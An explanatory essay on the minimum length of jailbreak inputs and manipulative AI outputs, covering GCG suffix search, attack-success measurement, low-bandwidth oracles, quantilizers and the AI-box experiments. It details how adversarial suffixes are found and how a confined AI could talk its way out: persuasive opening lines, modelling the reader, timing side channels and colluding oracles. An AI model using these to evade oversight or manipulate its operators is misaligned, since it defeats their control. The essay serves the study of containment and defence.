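# How short an effective adversarial input or manipulative output can be

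## What counts as short: tokens, bits and selection

An adversarial message is one built to make its receiver misbehave. The receiver may be a language model (a program that continues text, usually trained to act as a helpful assistant), an automated grader that scores the work of other programs, or a person. The message may be an input to an AI system, such as a user's request worded so that the model stops following its rules, or an output from one, such as text that deceives or manipulates its reader.

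The length of an adversarial input or manipulative output matters because length is one of the few properties of a message that an operator can control with certainty. Anyone can write a filter that cuts a message off after 100 characters, but nobody knows how to write one that catches every harmful sentence. If harmful messages have a minimum length, a cap below it guarantees safety, however capable the sender, because no harmful message fits. If there is no minimum, or a very small one, a cap makes the sender's job harder but doesn't guarantee safety.

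Whether a message counts as short depends on what one measures. Visible length is the amount of text. Information capacity is the number of different messages the sender could have sent instead. Selection is the amount of searching needed to find a message that works. An argument about one of these quantities often fails for another, because a long message can have tiny capacity and a message with large capacity can be easy to find.

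### Length and capacity

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are basic units of text such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*). English averages four to five characters per token (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*). Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Llama 2, an open model from 2023 that many attack studies use, has 32,000 tokens, and some newer models have 100,000 or more.

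Bits measure how much information a string can carry. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and k bits are enough to pick one item out of 2^k. Picking one token from 32,000 takes about 15 bits, since 2^15 is 32,768. A string of 20 arbitrary tokens therefore carries about 20 × 15 = 300 bits, which corresponds to around 2^300, or 10^90, possible strings.

The number of permitted messages sets the capacity, regardless of how long each message is. If a system may answer only by showing one of sixteen pages that its operators wrote in advance, its choice sends 4 bits, even though the reader sees a full page.

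Ordinary English falls between these cases because most of it is predictable. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon measured this predictability by having a person guess a text one character at a time. Given the previous 100 letters, the person guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100. From the pattern of right and wrong guesses, Shannon derived bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits on the entropy of English, which is the average information per character. The entropy would be about 4.8 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent.

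Researchers have since repeated Shannon's guessing game with language models, and his estimate has held up well. Scheibner and Bialek's group found values within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context, but the values kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, so one bit per character is probably a little high for text far into a long document. Zhong and colleagues measured 2.56 nats per token on 925 Reddit stories, or 3.7 bits per token, which is again close to one bit per character. Model-written text seems to carry about as much information per character as human text. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives rough estimates of 0.74 bits per character for long-form prose by GPT-5 and 0.77 for human prose.

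The conversions are then simple. Shannon took the average English word to be 4.5 letters long, or 5.5 characters with its space.

| Message | Visible length | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or a no | one word | 1 bit |
| One of sixteen prewritten pages | one page | 4 bits |
| A 20-word English sentence | about 110 characters | about 110 bits (70 to 140 on Shannon's bounds) |
| 20 arbitrary tokens | 20 tokens | about 300 bits |
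| A 200-word English message | about 1,100 characters | about 1,100 bits (660 to 1,430) |

Twenty tokens of ordinary fiction carry only about 74 bits at Zhong's rate, a quarter of what 20 arbitrary tokens can hold. Automated searches tend to produce strings that look like gibberish, which can hold more bits because they don't follow the patterns of ordinary writing. One bit per character is an average for normal text, so a length cap based on it underestimates how much a sender can fit in by writing abnormally. A 110-character limit that allows any sequence of letters and spaces lets through over 500 bits.

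### Selection

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an attack as transforming a request that the model should reject into another with the same intent that the model answers. One such attack is an adversarial suffix, where the attacker leaves the request unchanged and appends a string, usually found by automated search.

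Selection means choosing a message from many candidates because of its effect. Picking the best of N candidates applies log2 N bits of selection. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million random 20-token suffixes works on some model. An attacker who tries random suffixes will need about a million attempts, or roughly 2^20, so finding a working suffix takes about 20 bits of selection, even though the suffix can carry 300 bits. The other 280 bits are slack, because about 2^280 of the 2^300 possible suffixes would work.

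By the same arithmetic, a cap should work when it permits so few messages that probably none of them is harmful. A cap of k bits permits 2^k messages. If a fraction 2^−r of all messages are harmful, the expected number of harmful messages on the permitted list is 2^(k−r). When r is 20, a 10-bit cap gives an expected number of about 0.001, so the list very probably contains no harmful messages. A 30-bit cap gives about a thousand, and a sender able to search will find one. The visible length of the message does not affect the result. The calculation assumes that permitted messages are no more likely to be harmful than random ones. This assumption fails if the sender helped to write the list, or if the message answers a question to which a false "yes" would be disastrous.

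In practice, attackers do much better than random guessing. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It starts with a request that the model refuses and adds a suffix of 20 placeholder tokens. The search targets only the opening of the reply, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, on the theory that a model that has begun by agreeing will go on to comply. At each step, the program computes gradients, which estimate how changing each token would alter the probability of that opening, and uses them to shortlist 256 promising replacements for every position in the suffix. It then draws 512 single-token swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each, keeps the swap that makes the opening most likely, and repeats. Computing the gradients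 requires the model's weights, the numbers that define it, but Zou and colleagues found that suffixes built on open models also worked on some closed commercial ones.

Their runs lasted 500 steps, so each tested 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates, or about 2^18. This number measures the size of the search, not the rarity of working suffixes. The best of 256,000 random strings would reflect 18 bits of selection, but GCG builds each step on the winner of the step before. Choosing the best of 512 applies 9 bits, and 500 such choices could in principle add up to 4,500, far more than the suffix can hold. The final string may therefore be much rarer than one in 2^18. Measuring how rare working suffixes are would require drawing suffixes at random and counting how many work.

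Search can also improve while length stays fixed. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) modifies GCG, which is still the base of current work on suffixes. It keeps the 20-token suffix and the total of 500 steps, but replaces one long run with ten runs of 30 steps, then continues the four most promising results for another 50 steps each. The selection gives extra weight to the hardest requests. On Llama 2, the model they optimised against, success rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. A measurement of how short a working suffix can be therefore depends partly on how good the search was, and it can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

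Capacity limits the attacker again when the goal is to dictate exact words. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tried to force a small model to produce an exact continuation and needed about 8 input tokens for each output token. At that rate, a 20-token suffix could dictate two or three tokens. A jailbroken model may still write a page of instructions, because the suffix only has to change the model's response from refusal to compliance, and the model generates the page from what it has already learned. Predictable text also takes fewer adversarial tokens to force. Zou and colleagues used 20 adversarial tokens to make Vicuna-7B, another small open model, reproduce 88% of a set of exact harmful strings averaging 16 tokens each. At 3.7 bits per token, such a string holds about 60 bits, well below the 300 bits that 20 adversarial tokens can carry,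 which probably explains most of the gap between the two results.

### What an attack success rate measures

Claims about minimum length depend on what counts as working. The usual statistic is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack is judged to work by a stated method. The judge may be a person, another language model or a simple search for certain phrases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge is only a stand-in, often a poor one, for the criterion researchers care about.

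Many studies have judged attacks by searching the reply for refusal phrases. An appendix to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) prints the list of about thirty expressions, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". An attack counts as a success if the reply contains none of them. This rule counts pure nonsense as a success, and it counts a fully compliant answer as a refusal if the answer mentions in passing that the act is illegal.

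The error can be large. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models and judged the replies in three ways. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% by phrase search, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model that scored whether the reply was specific and convincing. The team read 50 replies from Vicuna that the classifier's procedure had selected, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The success rate of GCG suffixes on Vicuna fell less, from 90% by phrase search to 34% by the model judge.

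Other comparisons mostly agree. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured GCG's success rate on one very small model as 93.3% by phrase search and 62.6% with a GPT-4o judge. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that phrase search tracks human judgement poorly and that other automatic methods tend to overestimate success. The choice of model judge also matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluation methods and found that they differed substantially in how often they agreed with human labels. Older success rates for short attacks are best read as upper estimates, especially those from phrase search.

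The number of tries matters as much as the judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. Zou and colleagues mix single-try and multiple-try counts in their results. They took one reply per prompt from the ChatGPT and Claude models, but for Google's PaLM 2 they checked eight and counted a success if any of them complied.

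Nguyen and colleagues tested the extreme case, an attack that adds nothing to the request. They sent Llama 2 fifty harmful requests in their original wording. With one reply per request, the model judge found no successes. With 100 replies per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests. Here the attacker applies log2 100, or about 6.6 bits of selection, to the model's replies and none to the input. The true figure may well be lower than 50%, because some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, and taking the best of 100 gives the judge 100 chances to mistake a failure for a success. Even so, a minimum length for jailbreaks means little unless the number of attempts is stated.

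### Different receivers, different minimums

No single number covers models, graders and people, and results vary widely even among language models. Tan and colleagues' GCG attacks, as judged by GPT-4o, succeeded on 62.6% of requests to a model with half a billion parameters and on 4.0% of requests to one with 20 billion. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) also reports negligible success for suffix attacks on a 12-billion-parameter model. Short suffixes may still exist for the larger models, since a failed search does not rule them out. In Boreiko and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 9% of requests and a random-search attack succeeded on 95%, though the random-search attack used a longer message because it also wraps the request in a template.

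A grader is in some ways an easier target because it returns a score or a verdict. An attacker needs to change only that output, and the text that changes it need not make sense to anyone.

A human reader will not act on gibberish, so the sender has to use readable text, which carries about one bit per character. Nobody can compute gradients through a reader's brain, either. Each attempt also takes up someone's attention, and readers remember failed attempts and tell each other about them. A sender can make a million attempts against a model with modest computing power, but cannot make a million against one person. A sender who can test messages on a large audience, or on a good simulation of one reader, is much less limited in this way.

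People disagree about what a cap on output can achieve. Some argue that a short enough message is safe, because harmful messages are so rare that a small set of permitted answers will almost certainly contain none. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has offered a numerical estimate of how short that is. Others hold that one sentence can do harm if a capable sender chooses it well for a particular reader. A third view is that output limits protect large secrets, such as a model's weights, which are too big to send within a tight enough limit, but do not protect the people who read the output.

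## The view that a short enough message is safe

The idea that a length limit could make a dangerous AI safe to consult comes from work on oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. Even an oracle with no internet connection can influence the world through the people who read its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward if it escapes, and has at least one possible output that would lead its readers to release it. Under these assumptions, the oracle will find that output and send it.

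One of their two solutions is the low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a list L of permitted answers. If no answer on L leads to an escape, the oracle's intelligence doesn't matter, because it has nothing dangerous to choose. (Their other design puts no limit on length, but rewards the oracle only on occasions when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader.)

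In the most extreme version, the oracle can answer only "yes" or "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would get the oracle released. For more general answers, they suggest estimating K, the minimal size of a "nefarious message", and permitting only messages shorter than K. They don't give a value for K or a method of estimating it.

A short list can still be useful if the operators put the right things on it. For example, L could be a list of companies on a stock exchange, from which the oracle names the one whose shares it predicts will do best over the next week. Its reward is (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's actual rank, so the best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. With about a thousand companies, the answer carries 10 bits. The same method works for questions whose answers are hard to score.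 To find a promising research project, the operators can fund the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did than the random one.

### Why two safe answers can be unsafe together

A list of safe answers protects the operators only if the oracle optimises each answer separately. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require its reward to be episodic, meaning that the oracle tries to maximise only the reward for its next output. An oracle that optimised for later rewards could send a series of answers that are each harmless but lead to its release when someone combines them.

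Using several oracles can bring the problem back. Suppose the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can check the first half of the answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second, this is safe. If they can only check the two halves together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message, and both gain when the readers act on it. In the paper's notation, even if every answer in L is safe, L × L, the set of all pairs of answers, may contain dangerous ones.

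Low-bandwidth oracles therefore suit questions that break down into small parts, each of which the operators can verify before moving on. They are poorly suited to questions where giving an answer can make it come true. Because individually harmless messages could be harmful in combination, a cap on each message also needs a rule about how messages combine. A later section covers how far harmless messages add up in practice.

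### Christiano's estimate

Christiano estimated the minimum length of a harmful message while trying to design a trustworthy system. The system would consist of many copies of a person, or of a model that imitates one, who answer a hard question together by splitting it into easier ones. He worried that some messages, which he called attacks, would turn a cooperative reader into a saboteur, perhaps through a clever argument or a threat. Adding more copies doesn't help, because an argument that turns one copy will turn all of them. Splitting the question might help, if the pieces are too simple to contain an attack.

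To say how simple that is, Christiano measures a query by its probability instead of its length. He imagines picking a query at random by any method he might use that isn't actively malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability that he ends up with query Q, the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

which comes out in bits when the logarithm has base 2. A query that he would pick one time in a thousand has a complexity of about 10 bits, however many words it contains. Short gibberish, by contrast, is complex. In his illustration, 5% of the picks are uniformly random strings. If those strings were all 20 characters long and made of letters and spaces, each would have a complexity of about 99 bits. A limit on complexity would therefore keep out the kind of string that automated searches produce, while a limit on length might let it through.

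Limiting complexity also limits the number of messages. The probabilities of all queries add up to 1, so at most 2^k of them can have a complexity of k bits or less.

Splitting a query lowers its complexity when many queries share the same piece. For example, "When did this happen?" could come up while someone is working out whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Christiano's definition of complexity assumes that half of all randomly drawn queries are random pieces of other random queries. If each query has 16 pieces, a given piece gets at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the queries that lead to it. It is then simpler than any one of them as long as none accounts for more than 1/32 of that total, which means that the piece has to discard about 5 bits of information about where it came from. Christiano expected someone to find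 a better definition.

Christiano's estimate concerns the simplest attack on an unaided human, whom he takes to be a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist briefed on all the known risks. In a brute-force search for such attacks, a person who generates a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Christiano suspected that a little deliberate steering would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so he thought a search equivalent to 100 million random queries would be easy. He would have been surprised if it found an attack on a careful reader. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 queries would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming this for numbers like 10^30, but he wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear.

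These numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, or about 5 to 18 words of English at one bit per character and 5.5 characters per word. Christiano's safe region therefore ends at around a short phrase, and he would already distrust a channel that could carry any ordinary sentence of 18 words. If the sender can use arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the range is about two to seven tokens. One commentary on the scheme gave a range of 10 to 38 words of typical English, which is too high because it implies less than half a bit per character, below even the lower of Shannon's two bounds.

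### The low-bandwidth overseer

Christiano's scheme leads to what might be called a low-bandwidth overseer, a person who may only look at inputs from a fixed, finite set. The restriction covers the original query and everything other copies send back. The overseer can pass longer material along but cannot read it.

Because the set is finite, the operators could record the person's response to every entry and replace the person with the resulting lookup table. The table's responses would not change with mood or be swayed by a new argument, and testers could read every entry. At Christiano's pace of 30 seconds per query, reading 10^8 entries would take about 500 person-years, which a large organisation could manage, while reading 10^12 would take about 5 million person-years.

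The drawback is that the overseer loses any ability that depends on seeing a whole problem at once. In Christiano's example of translating from French, the quality falls if no translator may look at the entire sentence, and after enough rounds of splitting the group may know no French and have to look up words in a dictionary. He thought this might be acceptable if the group could still learn to safely use outside knowledge, including that of human translators. The group would need to be "universal", meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily good at reasoning even though each handles only simple pieces. Nobody has shown that a table of this kind would be universal.

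A group can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. Christiano describes a group that asks what the user wants, gets back some representation of the user's values, and then asks which action is best by those values. Each question looks innocent, but together they optimise the world for a model of the user that may be mistaken. This failure resembles that of the two 5-bit oracles, but it doesn't require anyone to be malicious.

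### How much selection can raise the risk

The earlier arithmetic for capped lists also gives an upper bound on the risk. Suppose a share p of ordinary messages would harm the reader, and an AI chooses which of N randomly drawn messages to send. The draw contains Np harmful messages on average, so the chance that it contains at least one is at most Np. Selection can therefore raise the risk from p to at most Np, even if the AI recognises every harmful message and sends one whenever it can.

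If p is 10^−12, choosing among 10^8 messages gives a risk of at most 10^−4, or one in ten thousand. Choosing among 10^12 gives a bound of 1, which is no guarantee at all. (With independent draws, the actual chance that a harmful message is available would be about 63%.) The result is just as sensitive to p as it is to N:

| Messages to choose from (N) | Bits of selection | Maximum risk if p = 10^−12 | Maximum risk if p = 10^−9 |
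|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 × 10^−12 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| 32 | 5 | about 3 × 10^−11 | about 3 × 10^−8 |
| 10^8 | 27 | 10^−4 | 0.1 |
| 10^9 | 30 | 0.001 | no guarantee |
| 10^12 | 40 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Read this way, Christiano's guess is about p. Someone who is confident that 10^8 queries contain no attack, but expects one among 10^30, has to think that p is well below 10^−8 but not much below 10^−30, a range of about 22 orders of magnitude.

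Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved a more general version of the bound in a 2016 paper on what she called quantilizers. An ordinary optimiser takes the highest-scoring action, whereas a quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, relying on a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as relying on the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

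The reason is that a quantilizer never takes an action with more than 1/q times its probability in the base distribution. Carey (2019) states this formally in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Summing over all harmful actions gives a total risk of at most p/q, which is Np again when q = 1/N. Christiano uses the same ratio when he extends his measure from single queries to distributions of queries. A distribution has complexity k if it makes no query more than 2^k times as likely as µ does, so k bits of selection can multiply the risk by at most 2^k.

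Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if an agent ever takes an action that has zero probability in the base distribution, because there is then no limit to how badly it can do. A length cap doesn't rule this out. An AI that composes its own short message isn't choosing from a random sample of ordinary ones, and it may write something that no person would have written. One can still apply the bound by treating every permitted string as equally likely, but then N is the number of permitted strings, p is the share of them that are harmful, and Np is the number of harmful strings on the list. The bound then shows only that a list with no harmful messages is safe, which was Armstrong and O'Rourke's starting point.

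Operators would get the full benefit of the selection bound only if they drew the candidates themselves and let the AI only choose among them. This may leave little to gain. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks in which the score given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted. On all three, quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the score. But only the strictest quantilizer on one task, which imitated the top 1%, did substantially better than imitating human demonstrations. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or bad consequences.

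### What nobody has measured

The weak point of the argument is p, which has to be the share of messages that would do harm in the situation where somebody reads them. That share can vary enormously between situations. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient is allergic to a drug and will act on the reply. "No" is harmless in most conversations, but if the patient is allergic, one of the two possible replies is dangerous, so p is 0.5 and even a one-bit answer is not guaranteed to be safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke's confidence in yes-or-no answers concerns a narrower harm, the release of the oracle, for which a tiny p is much more plausible.

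Christiano's brute-force search wouldn't settle the matter by itself either. If testers read 10^8 random queries and found no attack, they could conclude with 95% confidence that p, the chance that a random query is an attack, is below about 3 × 10^−8. But at that rate, 10^8 new queries could still include about three attacks on average, and an AI choosing among them could pick one. The search protects the overseer only if the overseer later sees exactly the queries that the testers have already read, in similar circumstances. This is the best argument for using a fixed list or lookup table instead of a plain length cap, because testers can check every entry without needing to know p.

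Showing that p is as low as 10^−12 would take about 3 × 10^12 clean queries. Ten people working at Christiano's pace would need 1.5 million years, or 1,500 years with the most favourable steering he imagined. Language models could answer the queries much faster, but the result would then apply only to models. People read huge numbers of ordinary messages, and very few of these turn a careful reader into a saboteur, which is some reason to think that p is small for that kind of harm. But nobody keeps count, and most of those messages reach people who don't control anything an AI would want.

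### Assuming that people are safe below N bits

The same idea has come up in the debate over guaranteed safe AI, a programme that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI's proposals against both before they take effect. Critics objected that a very capable AI could pass the check and still hide a message in the details of its solution. For example, there may be millions of acceptable designs for a bridge, and the AI could encode a message in which one it proposes.

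In reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) proposes requiring the AI to prove that its solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it controls at most one bit. The solution can be any length, because the problem determines its content. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann suggests an upper limit on the entropy of the AI's choice, meaning how many bits it can convey by picking one solution over another. A machine would have to check the proof and keep it from human readers, because a theorem can have many proofs and the AI could convey information by choosing among them.

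This cap is stricter than Christiano's and much harder to use. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, since natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally, and recommends it for problems such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. One commenter on the post asked what fraction of economically valuable work consists of tasks where people can formally verify both correctness and uniqueness. Arbital's *AI boxing* describes the difficulty more generally, saying that the channel must be useless for manipulating the operators but still carry information important enough to change events. People may be able to learn safely from a confined AI that certain theorems have proofs, but there is no known way to use that knowledge to save the world.

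The same commenter asked how anyone could write a reliable model of human psychology when the programme is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit it. Another commenter suggested that the model could consist of a single assumption: people are safe from any attack of fewer than N bits. This would be a sound overapproximation, meaning a model that leaves out most of the detail but never classifies anything unsafe as safe. If each use of the AI conveys at most one bit, the operators would also have to stop after fewer than N uses.

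The commenter who proposed the assumption listed several problems with it. N probably depends on time, because 1,000 adversarial bits in a minute are more dangerous than the same number spread over a year. The AI may also have channels that the operators didn't count, such as its response time or energy use, and these can easily carry more information than the official one. If a "yes" can arrive at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, the timing adds about 10 bits to a one-bit answer, unless the operators hold every reply until a fixed time. Several AI systems that can coordinate may have to share one budget, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's two oracles would.

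Other critics reject the whole approach. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk against formal verification was one of the critiques Ammann was answering, replied that it was "risible" to claim that sound approximations can be both feasible and useful, and called the programme vaporware. A defender objected that the programme was less than a year old and that several funded projects were about to test it. Neither side had a value for N. The commenter who proposed the assumption admitted that nobody knows a good one, and suggested using the first few bits to ask the AI how to establish a higher safe limit, which would require trusting the AI's answer before that limit was established.

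## The view that one sentence can be enough

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued with people who thought they could contain a dangerous AI by sealing it in a computer and letting it communicate only by text. They were sure nothing it typed could make them release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours, and to pay $10 if the other player, the gatekeeper, still refused to let him out. He won that game and then a second one for $20.

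After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for what became known as the AI-box experiment. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick doesn't count, and the AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must keep talking until time is up but can resist in any way, including by ignoring every argument. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players then assume that the AI has supplied one. The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more.

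LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, lists five AI box games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, and reports that both won many but not all of their games. Yudkowsky won his first three and lost the last two. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game in which the gatekeeper had to hold out for two hours but released the AI.

If the reports are honest, some people who expect to resist give in to another human within a few hours. The reports don't show how common this is. Yudkowsky's policy was to accept only gatekeepers who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. His gatekeepers approached him, while Corwin approached his own and set no time limit. Money may also have mattered. Yudkowsky dropped his policy for his last three games, when people who seemed merely curious offered him much higher stakes. Only one of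 them released him, and that gatekeeper had decided beforehand not to care about the money and later guessed that Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a real motive to win.

The secrecy rule stops people from reading a transcript and saying that the argument wouldn't have worked on them, but it also stops anyone from checking what happened. A gatekeeper might have agreed to announce a release because the announcement would make the public take AI risk more seriously, and a real AI couldn't use that argument. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". However, a real gatekeeper would have to hold out for much longer than two hours, against something more capable than a human player.

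The games were also long. Tuxedage, another person who played the AI, lost a paid game that ran for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. At one bit per character, that is roughly 70,000 bits.

### One sentence instead of two hours

Yudkowsky later proposed a harder version of the game, which the thread *AI box* discussed. The gatekeeper can end the game at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told friends that they will do so as soon as the game starts. The AI player can prepare one sentence and send it immediately, so the gatekeeper sees at least that much. Yudkowsky hadn't played this version, but he gave himself a decent chance of winning if the stakes were high enough and the gatekeeper believed they could keep a superhuman AI in a box.

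One commenter put the chat system's limit at about four tweets, or 560 characters at the length Twitter then allowed. In ordinary English, that is around 560 bits, well above the 100 bits at which Christiano would distrust a channel. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Christiano's numbers give no reason to think a long sentence is safe. They differ over messages of a few words.

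The opening sentence also only has to stop the gatekeeper from typing two words, after which the AI player can send more sentences. Several people compared it to the first line of a novel. Others suggested a warning about a rival company's AI, a plea for mercy, or text that looks like a message from the gatekeeper's manager. Readers "destroyed" most of these immediately, but at least two hesitated over an AI that offered useful advice and asked for nothing.

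Operators could block this route by shutting the AI down after its first message, whatever the message says. They would then have to get everything they want from that one message.

### Why a few bits might be enough

A message's effect depends on what the receiver already knows and wants. "It's benign" can end weeks of fear for a patient waiting for a test result, but it means nothing to a stranger who reads it by accident. The words carry about 11 bits of information, and the rest of the effect comes from the patient's situation. Jailbreaks work similarly, since a short suffix makes the model output instructions it already contains. A cap on length limits how many reactions the sender can choose between, but not how strong each reaction is.

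A sender who knows the receiver well can therefore influence them with very few words. One commenter imagined an AI opening with a line that only the gatekeeper's dead child or spouse would have said. Almost all the information that makes such a line effective is the AI's knowledge of the gatekeeper, which the message doesn't have to contain. A good model of the gatekeeper also lets the AI test millions of drafts, far more than it could try on the actual person.

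Knowing the reader helps the AI recognise a harmful message if the list contains one, which brings the actual risk closer to the upper bound of Np. It doesn't add harmful messages to the list, so the guarantee behind a short list still holds. But it changes which p matters, because a sentence that would harm one reader in a billion may be certain to harm this reader on this particular day.

The last part of the argument is that defenders can't list weaknesses they haven't imagined. When people say that no argument could convince them, Yudkowsky replies that they just haven't found one yet. He refused to explain how he won, telling readers to "respect the unknown unknowns". A gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage in an earlier game, however, said they already knew about the weakness that Tuxedage exploited, but hadn't prepared for it because they hadn't expected it to matter.

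A commenter in the *AI box* thread pointed out that someone can always find a reason not to be swayed by a proposed sentence, but that this doesn't mean no sentence would sway a person who actually faces the AI. A defender who reads a list of failed suggestions learns very little about the sentences nobody thought of.

### Limiting what the AI knows about its readers

If knowledge of the reader makes short messages dangerous, operators should limit what the AI learns as well as what it says. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues for more research on AI systems that don't model people at all, on the grounds that a system with an accurate model of humans would need only a small change to manipulate them.

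The essay's example is an AI that designs a city's transit system. Reviewers look at the design and the arguments for it, and approve it if it seems good. If the AI knows how reviewers judge designs, it may have found one that looks good to them but isn't. If it knows only about transit, a design that looks good is more likely to be good. Some risk remains, because reviewers who keep rejecting designs and adjusting the AI will slowly select for designs that fool them. According to the essay, this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside an AI that optimises for approval directly.

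Keeping an AI ignorant of people is difficult. An AI that designs a transit system has to account for the passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it. It is also hard to specify a useful task correctly for an AI that has no model of what people want. The essay suggests training in artificially generated worlds instead of on human text and video. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so this option is largely unavailable for them.

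Withholding information about the particular reader is more realistic. Operators can keep names out of the system, erase its memory between sessions and change readers without warning. One proposal adds a second gatekeeper, unknown to both the AI and the first gatekeeper, who reads the transcripts and must also agree to any release. AI players recommend tailoring arguments to the gatekeeper's personality and weaknesses, but a confined AI can do this only if it can learn what they are. It may still learn a lot from the gatekeeper's messages, so operators would have to restrict those too.

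### How much an observed bit can add

A result from control theory puts a number on the value of observation. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare a controller that acts blindly with one that first observes the system it is trying to control. They measure success by how much the controller reduces the system's entropy, which here means the uncertainty about its state. They proved that

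ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X;C).

The left side is the reduction a controller achieves with observation. The first term on the right is the largest reduction any blind action could achieve from any starting distribution. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's state C, or how many bits the controller has learned about the system. Each observed bit therefore raises the upper bound on the total reduction by one bit.

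In their simplest example, the system is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and the controller can flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because a flipped random switch is still random. A controller that sees the switch can flip it whenever it is at 1, so it always ends at 0, and one bit of observation removes one bit of uncertainty.

The bound limits the total reduction in uncertainty, but a single extra bit of information can sometimes remove much more than one bit of uncertainty. Suppose a computer picks one of 32 strings at random, giving 5 bits of uncertainty, and a player guesses the string. A correct guess resets the string to all zeros, and a wrong one leaves it unchanged. The best blind guess lowers the uncertainty only to 4.94 bits. A player who sees four of the five bits can lower it to 2.83, and one who sees all five can lower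 it to zero, so the fifth bit alone removes 2.83 bits. The theorem still holds. The largest blind reduction possible in this game, across all starting distributions, is 1 bit, so the ceiling with five observed bits is 6, and the total reduction is only 5. When someone withholds information from an AI, the last missing detail can therefore matter far more than the earlier ones.

The theorem doesn't measure how bad the outcomes are. An AI that always ends up confined and one that always ends up released both leave zero uncertainty, so entropy can't distinguish them. Touchette and Lloyd point out that entropy is only one possible criterion and that other problems need different ones, such as a cost function. An action chosen without observing the system can also be catastrophic if the system includes a button that does the damage.

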